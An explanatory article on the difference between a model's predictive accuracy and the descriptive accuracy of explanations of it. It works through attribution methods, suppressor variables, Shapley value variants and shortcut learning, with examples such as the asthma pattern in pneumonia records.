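# Predictive accuracy versus descriptive accuracy: why a model can validate well yet explain its outputs through irrelevant features

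## What predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy measure

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns measurements into a prediction, using numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. Its predictive accuracy is how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Descriptive accuracy is how well an explanation of the model captures the relationships the model has learned. Either can be high while the other is low. A model may also predict new data well while an explanation of its outputs points to features with no evident bearing on the task, such as the snow behind a wolf in a photograph. It is then unclear whether the fault lies with the model, the explanation or the person reading it.

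### Training a model and checking its predictions

Suppose a bank has records showing how much several thousand customers each put into two investments and how much capital each held ten years later. The two amounts invested are the features, or inputs, and the final capital is the target the model tries to predict. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so that C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. To train the model, a computer starts with arbitrary weights, compares the predictions with the recorded capital, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For amounts like these, the loss is usually the average squared error. A deep neural network is trained the same way, but it has millions of weights or more and nonlinear steps between its layers, so nobody can tell how it behaves by reading its weights, as we can with the linear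 model.

A low loss on the training rows proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Practitioners therefore split the data into three sets. They fit the weights on a training set and use a validation set to monitor the loss during training and choose between versions of the model. They keep a test set unused until the end, because choosing repeatedly by validation results fits the choice to the quirks of the validation set. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on combining models, uses the term "validation overfitting" for models that score well on the validation set but fail on new data.

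A familiar sign of ordinary overfitting is that training loss keeps falling while validation loss begins to climb. From about that point, the model is learning chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere, though a model can also fit noise without any such climb. People say that a model validates well if its validation loss stays low and its test error is also small. This judgment is based only on comparing the model's outputs with the targets.

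### Three attributions for one linear model

Attribution is the usual tool for explaining a particular output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes it as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. The choice of how to split the prediction matters a good deal, even in the simplest case.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that fits the bank. Let the model be C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and take a customer who put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is $115,000. Three simple methods give these attributions:

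| Method | Rule | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output rises with the feature | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | That rate, multiplied by the feature's value | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Deletion | Output now, minus output with the feature set to zero | 105,000 | 10,000 |

In a linear model, the gradient for each input is its weight. Deleting the first investment lowers the prediction from 115,000 to 10,000, a difference of 105,000, and deleting the second lowers it from 115,000 to 105,000, a difference of 10,000. Deletion agrees with gradient times input because setting xᵢ to zero in a linear formula removes exactly the term wᵢxᵢ.

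The gradient ranks the second investment far above the first, and the other two methods reverse the order. All three are correct, because the gradient shows where the next dollar would earn most, while the other two show where this customer's money came from. A reader who confuses the two will find the explanation bizarre, even though the model and the method are both working properly.

When a model is nonlinear, even methods meant to measure the same thing can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though x is the model's only feature. Deletion gives 1, because setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Interactions between features add to the problem, because one number per feature cannot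 fully describe how the effect of one feature depends on another. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for gradient times input, deletion and three related methods, the scores in every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only where the model behaves linearly.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with interactions by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a linear model, the common "interventional" version equals weight × (value − average value). A feature at its average therefore gets no credit, however large its weight.

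Each of these methods requires choosing what represents a feature's absence, such as zero, the average, a black pixel or a blurred image. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because explanations of the same model can differ this much, some of the odd features in them must come partly from the method.

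### Where each error enters

The terms for this distinction come largely from *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which lists three criteria for an interpretation: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

Errors in predictive accuracy arise when the practitioner fits the model. If the model approximates the relationships in the data poorly, anything extracted from it is unlikely to describe those relationships correctly. Test-set accuracy is the standard measure, but Murdoch and colleagues attach conditions to it. The test data must resemble the population of interest (patients from one hospital may not represent patients from another), no class of cases must have errors much larger than the average, and the predictions should not change much when the model is trained on slightly less data.

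Errors of descriptive accuracy enter later, when someone analyses the fitted model. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as how objectively an interpretation method describes what the model has learned. The explanation is therefore judged against the model, including whatever the model has got wrong, whereas the model itself was judged against the world, or at least the data, at the fitting stage. Anyone who uses a model's explanation to learn about the world is subject to the errors from both stages.

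An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different account of the same genomic model, and all three accounts can be accurate.

Yu, the framework's senior author, has since widened it. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) expand predictive accuracy into a "reality check" that uses several metrics across important subpopulations. They also make the three requirements the lowest of five tiers that an interpretation method should pass. Under descriptive accuracy, they add that the people concerned should be able to understand the output. That is sensible, but understandability is a different property from descriptive accuracy, and an explanation can have either without the other.

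According to Murdoch and colleagues, predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict. A person can read a short list of rules or a small linear model directly, so its descriptive accuracy is high almost by construction, but it may predict worse on complicated data. A large network may predict very well on images but be hard to describe. Researchers disagree about how common this conflict is. The 2019 preprint of Murdoch and colleagues' paper, *Interpretable machine learning*, says that practitioners "often" face the trade-off, while the published version says "sometimes". The paper also includes a counterexample. Letham and colleagues derived seven if–then rules from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, and the rules predicted stroke within a year with competitive accuracy. A 2025 review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*,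 cites one comparison that found a limited penalty for interpretable models and another that found no direct trade-off.

Any conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy arises in the choice of model. Predictive accuracy is fixed after training, so the choice of attribution method doesn't affect the test score. A good test score is therefore compatible with explanations of any quality.

### Explaining the world and explaining a model

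Statistics has an older use of "explain" that is easy to confuse with this one. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) uses "explaining" to mean testing a causal theory about the world and "predicting" to mean forecasting new observations. She complains that researchers in many fields infer a model's predictive power from its explanatory power. She proposes treating the two as separate dimensions, so that any model has some amount of each. For example, navigators continued to rely on the predictions of Ptolemaic astronomy after astronomers had refuted its theory.

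Her appendix shows that the gap is more than a matter of attitude. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts: noise in the target, squared bias (how far off the model is on average, over many possible samples) and variance (how much the fitted model would move from one sample to another). Someone testing a theory wants the bias as low as possible. Someone forecasting wants the lowest total, and may accept some bias to get it. Leaving out a feature that truly matters adds bias, but it also removes the variance that comes from estimating its weight. If the feature is uncorrelated with those that stay, the condition that Shmueli quotes reduces to a short one: leaving it out improves prediction when

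σ² > β² Σx²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β the feature's true weight and Σx² the sum of its squared values over the training rows. With 100 rows, a feature with mean 0 and mean square 1, a true weight of 0.1 and a noise variance of 4, the right-hand side is 1. The model without the real cause predicts better.

A correct attribution for that smaller model assigns no importance to the missing cause. It describes the model exactly, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a list of causes. Descriptive accuracy in the 2019 sense therefore does not measure explanatory power in Shmueli's sense. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation techniques cannot verify whether a relationship is causal.

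### Three causes of an odd explanation

When an explanation cites a feature that seems irrelevant, the explanation may misrepresent the model, the model may actually rely on the feature, or the observer may be wrong about what matters. The first problem requires a different explanation method, the second requires different training data or a different model, and the third requires the observer to reconsider, so misdiagnosing the cause wastes effort on the wrong remedy.

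Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but withheld body mass index. Interventional Shapley values were correctly zero for body mass index. Observational Shapley values, which fill in unknown features from their correlations with known ones, gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. This clearly misreports the model, because changing a person's recorded body mass index could not change the output.

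Chen and colleagues see a use for the observational version. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. The interventional ranking was much better for showing loan applicants what to change. They conclude that an attribution can be true to the model or true to the data, and that the choice depends on the purpose. Descriptive accuracy concerns the model, so by that standard the credit given to body mass index is an error, even though it might be useful to an epidemiologist.

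An explanation can also misreport what a model uses and still look sensible. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. A loan officer would find that explanation plausible, whereas one that cites snow attracts suspicion. Counting strange explanations will therefore miss the misreports that seem sensible.

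Inspecting a model can show which patterns it relies on. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study by Caruana and colleagues, who predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model built from separate curves and pairwise terms that a person can examine one by one. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This explanation described the model accurately, and the pattern matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and fewer of them died. Using the model to decide who needs a bed would have been dangerous, since asthmatic patients' lower risk depended on care that the model would have made them less likely to receive. Murdoch and colleagues also cite work in which a classifier meant to separate huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow and ignored the animals. A map that highlights the snow accurately describes that classifier.

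Observers can also misjudge which features are relevant to a prediction, though their mistakes get less attention. One way to grade attributions is to draw a box around the object in a picture and measure how much of the credit falls inside it. This counts credit outside the box as error, but an object's setting may be fair evidence of what the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method also gave credit to the leaf. Ancona and colleagues describe a similar case in handwritten digits, where one method gave high scores to the empty middle of a zero. The absence of a stroke there is a reasonable clue that the digit is a zero.

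A heatmap alone does not settle which of these has happened, though information from outside it sometimes can. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from artefacts of altering the input. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the distinction impossible to draw for an erroneous heatmap, which is too strong if it means that nobody can ever find out. Chen and colleagues knew which features their model had received, and Murdoch and colleagues recommend simulated data because the right answer is then known in advance. Sometimes an experiment on the model is enough. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical cow-or-camel classifier that actually separates meadow from desert, and proposes testing that hypothesis by giving the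 classifier pictures of animals in both settings.

Strictly, descriptive accuracy fails only when an explanation misreports how the model works. An accurate map of a snow detector has high descriptive accuracy, and so does an accurate map of a model that sensibly uses the leaf. Other authors call this property faithfulness or fidelity. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge trusts an account of a reoffending score that does not reflect how the model produced it.

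In practice, people often stretch "descriptive accuracy" to cover reliance as well, calling an explanation poor because it shows a model using the wrong feature. This is partly a result of how explanations are evaluated. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes its validation as an open problem, with different proxies giving different results. Agreement with human expectations is much easier to score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes the consequence. Such a score does little harm while the model reasons roughly as people do, because a faithful explanation will also be plausible. But when the model has learned something strange, a faithful explanation looks strange too and scores lower. If a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them,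 an explanation that highlights the wolf would score higher than one that correctly highlights the snow.

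## What it means for a feature to be irrelevant

People call a feature relevant for at least five different reasons, and a feature can be relevant in one of these senses while being irrelevant in another:

- It is associated with the target. Someone who learned its value, and nothing else, would have reason to revise their prediction of the target.
- The model uses it. Changing that input, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the output.
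- It improves prediction on new data. A model that has it predicts unseen cases better than the best model without it.
- It causes the target. Altering it in the world would alter the target.
- Experts expect it. People who know the field would name it if someone asked them what matters.

The snow behind the wolves is associated with the label, and the classifier uses it, which improves its predictions on photographs from the same source. But the snow does not make the animal a wolf rather than a husky, and a zoologist explaining how to tell the two apart would not mention it.

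Less obviously, a feature can cause the target without being associated with it. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, describe an exam in which doing the homework is worth four points and attending a review session is worth two. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who attend have done the homework, compared with three quarters of those who don't. Students who attend therefore average 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 points, and the others average 4 × ¾ = 3. Attendance alone does not help predict the score, although attending raises it. A model given both features can predict every score exactly, but only by using attendance.

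The table adds three more cases: a spare thermometer, a patient's age and a column of random numbers.

| Feature | Associated with target | Model uses it | Improves prediction on new data | Causes target | Experts expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, in photographs of wolves and huskies | Yes | Yes | Yes, on similar photographs | No | No |
| Review session, in the exam | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
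| A second thermometer, when a model of bicycle rentals reads only the first | Yes | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Age, when it shifts blood pressure but not the risk of a disease | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the expert |
| Random numbers that an overfitted model has picked up | No | Yes | No | No | No |

### A suppressor variable, worked through

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model given a patient's age can subtract the normal blood pressure for that age from the measured value and base its prediction on the difference. Age is then a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no association with the disease but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

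The smallest version has two features. Let y be the target and d a disturbance, independent of each other and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

The model x₁ − x₂ returns y exactly, so its error is zero. But x₂ equals d, which is independent of y. The best prediction of y from x₂ alone is therefore always the mean of y, 0, which gives an average squared error of 1.

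With x₁ alone, the best prediction has the form b·x₁. Its error is y − b(y + d) = (1 − b)y − bd, and the average squared error is (1 − b)² + b². This is smallest at b = ½, where it equals 0.5. If we instead keep the model x₁ − x₂ but delete x₂ by setting it to its mean, the prediction becomes y + d. This misses the target by d, so the average squared error is 1.

| Prediction | Average squared error |
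|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| The same model with x₂ set to its mean | 1 |
| Best prediction from x₁ alone, ½x₁ | 0.5 |
| Best prediction from x₂ alone, always 0 | 1 |

Deleting x₂ therefore confirms that the model depends on it. The test even overstates how much x₂ improves prediction, because the model does no better than guessing the mean after the deletion, whereas refitting it without x₂ could bring the error down to 0.5.

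In a single case with y = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. Both scores are computed correctly, but a reader would be wrong to take the −2 to mean that high values of x₂ go with low values of the target.

The example also complicates the idea of a model using a feature. If d rises by 1 in the world, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1 and the output doesn't change. The output changes only if someone edits the entry for x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues apply this to hiring. A weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from another measurement so that the output no longer depends on it.

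### The case for marking only associated features

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should never mark a feature like x₂ as important. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that any feature a method gives a significantly non-zero score be statistically associated with the target. They consider this property necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

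Their argument starts from how people use explanations. An engineer looks for shortcuts in the training data, a biologist for genes worth studying, and a doctor for something to treat. Each assumes that a highlighted feature has something to do with the target. That assumption is unsafe if the method may also highlight suppressors, because the score doesn't show which features are suppressors. For example, a diagnostic model might use the patient's sex only to correct a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex might conclude that sex affects the disease, while a doctor who knows that it doesn't might reject a good model.

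The sign of a score can mislead too. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A diabetic patient who had eaten nothing and a healthy patient who had eaten 100 units would both have an expected reading of 125. The larger the breakfast, the less a given reading points to diabetes. Shapley values for carbohydrate therefore come out negative, as though a large breakfast protected against the disease.

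Many popular methods fail the requirement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-class problem much like the one above. Feature x₁ carries the class plus noise, and x₂ carries only noise that has correlation c with the noise in x₁. The weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

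1 to −c·s₁/s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, values that the paper uses for one of its illustrations, the ratio is 1 to −1.01, so the useless-looking feature has slightly the larger weight. In other settings its weight is more than twice as large. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove it.

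Whenever c is not zero, the gradient gives x₂ a non-zero score, and so do integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, and SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, also give x₂ a non-zero score. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much the error grows, gives x₂ a positive score, as does deletion. Counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change that would flip a decision, include changes to both x₁ and x₂.

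A few methods give x₂ a score of exactly zero. The simplest is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the worked example the output equals y, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Like the other methods that give x₂ zero, Pattern uses information about how the features vary together in the data, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) found the same division in a benchmark on simulated images. It used 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. A class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so the upper-right pixels could help a classifier only by letting it remove the distractor from the upper-left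 ones. At the strongest signal, simple linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on held-out images.

The researchers then measured how well each method ranked class-related pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance scored the corner with only the distractor higher than the corner with only the signal.

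These scores depend heavily on the answer key, which counts a pixel as important if it carries the class signal. Pattern, the winning method, measures the covariance between each pixel and the output of a classifier that is nearly always right, so it computes almost the same quantity as the key. A perfect list of the classifier's weights would score lower because it would include pixels that the classifier uses but that don't carry the class signal. The benchmark shows that many attribution maps are poor guides to association, which is a different failing from misdescribing the classifier. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging, and that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate.

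A later experiment from the same research group is harder to answer in this way. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the networks could use the watermark as a shortcut. The second had it on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their score for separating the classes, on the same kind of scale, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative.

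Five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Some of that importance may be warranted even for the networks trained without watermarks, since they lost a little accuracy when one appeared. But the networks differed a good deal in how they treated the watermark, and the maps barely reflected those differences, which made them poor guides to the model as well as to the data.

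### Information that depends on the other features

A natural reply to Haufe and colleagues is that x₂ is informative about y once we know x₁. If we know only that x₁ = 3, our best guess for y is 1.5, with considerable uncertainty. If we then learn that x₂ = 2, we know that y must be 1. On this view, x₂ is relevant, and a method that marks it as relevant is correct.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of association between a feature and the target. A feature is unconditionally associated with the target if it is informative on its own. It is conditionally associated if it adds information to a given set of other features. Neither implies the other. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the odds for the target even, but the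 two together determine it. Conversely, a noisy copy of a feature may be strongly associated with the target but add nothing once we know the original.

The two coins are a difficult case for the statistical association property. A model that compares them is always right and uses both, but neither coin is associated with the target by itself. An explanation that obeyed the property could not assign importance to either coin. Martin and Haufe accept that measuring the importance of one feature at a time is not enough, although Haufe is also the senior proponent of the property.

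Another remedy from the group has the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts Pattern to nonlinear models by applying it in the neighbourhood of one input. The paper demonstrates the method on a target that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one of the signals plus or minus a disturbance, and a third contains only the disturbance. The method correctly gives the third feature zero and credits the other two. But each of those two is also independent of the target on its own, for the same reason as the coins. Crediting them is sensible, but it breaks the property as Haufe and colleagues define it.

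How much this matters depends partly on how often associations cancel in real data. The benchmark paper calls structural relationships that leave no statistical trace "rather irrelevant in practice". Exact cancellation, as in the exam example, is probably rare, but partial cancellation is easier to find. In ratings of about 6,500 wines, König and colleagues found that residual sugar was among the features whose removal hurt prediction most, although sugar by itself accounted for little of the loss. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on the predicted rating, so each masks the other's effect unless the model includes both.

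Conditional association is awkward when one feature nearly copies another. Each is dispensable given the other, so a strict conditional measure would give both almost no importance, even if they jointly determine the outcome. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can reveal more than one kind of association. They show a model of daily bicycle rentals that explains 90% of the variance in test data. Two standard importance measures, one that shuffles a feature and one that retrains the model without it, rank this model's leading features differently. Because the two methods measure different things, their disagreement does not show that either has failed.

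Martin and Haufe try to keep the benefits of context without crediting suppressors. Their version of Shapley values measures how a feature relates to the target when someone sets the other features by hand instead of observing them. If we set a patient's glucose reading by hand, breakfast would no longer bear on whether the reading pointed to diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. Glucose still gets credit for what it reveals after the correction for breakfast. The method requires a correct diagram of what causes what, and two fitted models for every feature combined with every subset of the others. It also describes the process behind the data, not any particular trained model. Carbohydrate gets zero even though a model that corrects for breakfast lowers its output when someone raises the carbohydrate input.

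### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over suppressors overlaps with the choice Chen and colleagues describe between being true to the model and being true to the data. Observational Shapley values are calculated by filling in missing features using their correlations with the known ones, and interventional values by drawing the missing features from their usual range regardless of the known ones.

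Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version using a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is ½. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by ½. The observational version splits that excess equally, giving ¼ to x₂ even though the model ignores it, while the interventional version gives x₂ zero. Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so we should measure relevance by what happens when we set an input and leave the rest alone.

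The usual objection, which Chen and colleagues credit to Frye and others, is that this feeds the model combinations that could never occur, such as a copy that differs from the original in the copied-feature example. A model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

The observational version is true to the data but does not meet Haufe and colleagues' standard, as the earlier case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 shows. The expected output is 0 if we know neither feature, 1.5 if we know only x₁, 0 if we know only x₂, and 1 if we know both. Learning x₂ changes the expectation by 0 if we know nothing else and by −0.5 if we already know x₁. The observational Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these changes, −0.25, and x₁ gets 1.25. The interventional values are −2 for x₂ and 3 for x₁. The observational version shrinks the share of the suppressor, x₂, without removing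 it, because it reflects conditional as well as unconditional association. "True to the data" therefore covers at least two standards, and x₂ is irrelevant under Haufe and colleagues' standard but not under the observational Shapley value.

A different choice of model can sometimes narrow the gap. In their gene-expression experiment, Chen and colleagues first used the lasso, a linear method that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they replaced it with the elastic net, which spreads weight across the group, interventional values also spread the credit, because the model itself was closer to the structure of the data. Changing the model doesn't help with suppressors, since accurate prediction depends on them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

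A descriptively accurate explanation of the model x₁ − x₂ must include x₂, because the model uses it. Gjølbye and colleagues similarly fit their explanation method to the model's behaviour, because fitting it to the true labels would explain the task instead of the model. Haufe and colleagues are right that readers can easily draw the wrong inference from a score alone. A reader cannot tell from a score of −2 that x₂ is there to cancel noise in x₁. Dropping x₂ from the explanation would hide this correction, but a sentence or a diagram of how the features are related could describe it.

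### Twenty features of pure noise

In the suppressor example, a feature with no association to the target improves the model. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, built the opposite case, where a model uses features that don't help it predict. They generated 20 features and a target as independent random numbers, so no feature was related to the target, alone or in combination. They then trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on a small sample with the software's default settings.

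The trees fit chance patterns in the training sample. Average interventional Shapley values showed which features the trees were using. Permutation importance on test data was about zero for all 20, because shuffling a feature that contributes only noise does not, on average, make predictions of new cases worse.

Both results are correct. The permutation scores would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what drives the model's outputs, because they suggest that the model ignores its inputs. A scientist looking for predictors of the target would wrongly conclude from the Shapley values that some of the features predict it. But this model did not validate well. The best possible prediction was the average of the target, and the overfitted trees did worse than that, so comparing their test error with the average's would have exposed the problem before anyone asked for an explanation.

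Permutation importance does not always give noise a score of zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives counterexamples in both directions to reading it as a measure of unconditional association. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, suppose x₁ is pure noise, x₂ is an exact copy of it, and the model is again x₁ − x₂. The output is always 0, which is the best available prediction for an unrelated target with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match with its copy and raises the error to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2 even though the model's output never changes on real cases.

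## Why a test set cannot show which features a model uses

Testing a model on a randomly held-out part of the data can reveal memorisation, but not reliance on patterns created by how the data were collected, because those patterns appear equally in the training and test data. If several features carry the same information, the test score is the same whichever of them the model uses. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) notes, in a study of childhood pneumonia, that a headline metric describes how well a model predicts, not the evidence it used.

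### A shortcut that beats the genuine cue

Suppose half the X-rays in a dataset show a disease. A shortcut, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, matches the label in 95% of cases, and a genuine cue, such as a shadow on the lung, matches it in 90%. Among X-rays with the same label, errors in the two cues are independent.

The two cues agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases, and any reasonable classifier then gives their common answer. They conflict in the other 14%. The shortcut is right and the genuine cue wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The shortcut is therefore right in 68% of conflicts, so the most accurate classifier always follows it. Its answers match the shortcut in every case, so it scores 95%, while a classifier that uses only the genuine cue scores 90%.

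Now suppose the shortcut becomes random, as it might in a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody.

| Classifier | Accuracy, same source | Loss, same source | Accuracy, shortcut random | Loss, shortcut random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of both cues | 95% | 0.12 | 50% | 0.79 |
| Genuine cue only | 90% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |

Validation loss favours the wrong classifier, just as accuracy does. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. When the shortcut is random, the wrong classifier's loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving each label a probability of 50%, because it is often confidently wrong.

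An accurate attribution might not reveal the problem. In the best probability estimate, the scanner mark (the shortcut) moves the log-odds of disease up or down by 2.94, and the lung shadow (the genuine cue) moves them by 2.20. An explanation of the probability would therefore give the shadow three quarters of the mark's weight, which looks fairly reassuring even though the shadow never changes the classifier's decision.

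The test set does contain evidence against this classifier. In the 5% of cases where the scanner mark disagrees with the label, the classifier is always wrong, while the classifier that uses the genuine cue is right 90% of the time. But an analyst can make that comparison only after suspecting the scanner mark and recording where it appears.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem a structural failure, because a model that ignores the shortcut cannot achieve the best possible score on the data. It cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, in which case the best predictor for those photographs has to use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in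 Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts from medical imaging, including chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on X-rays, and the make of an MRI scanner.

### Asthma in the pneumonia records

Researchers first noticed the asthma pattern described above during a large project in the mid-1990s. The project, recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset the best network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than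 guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. The researchers reasoned that if the rules contained this pattern, the networks must have learned it too. They could have repaired the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else might need repair. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing the sign of one weight.

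The researchers found the asthma pattern in a different model fitted to the same kind of records, and inferred that the network had learned it too without looking inside the network. The inference is sensible because the pattern would improve any model's predictions, but it does not show how heavily the network relied on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their readable model of curves and pairwise terms to one of the same datasets. It contained 46 features, from age to chest X-ray findings, for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

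Besides the asthma pattern, the model had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, patterns that went unnoticed in the 1990s project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. A later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned the same things about chest pain and heart disease. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well.

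None of this could lower the test score, because the test patients came from the same records, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that predicting these patterns improves the model's test score. He adds that the model is good for a health insurer and needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on treatment. The records show who dies under the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know. But a doctor deciding whom to send home wants to know who would die without hospital care, and the records hardly show that for asthmatics, so asthma is a shortcut only for the doctor's question.

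### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

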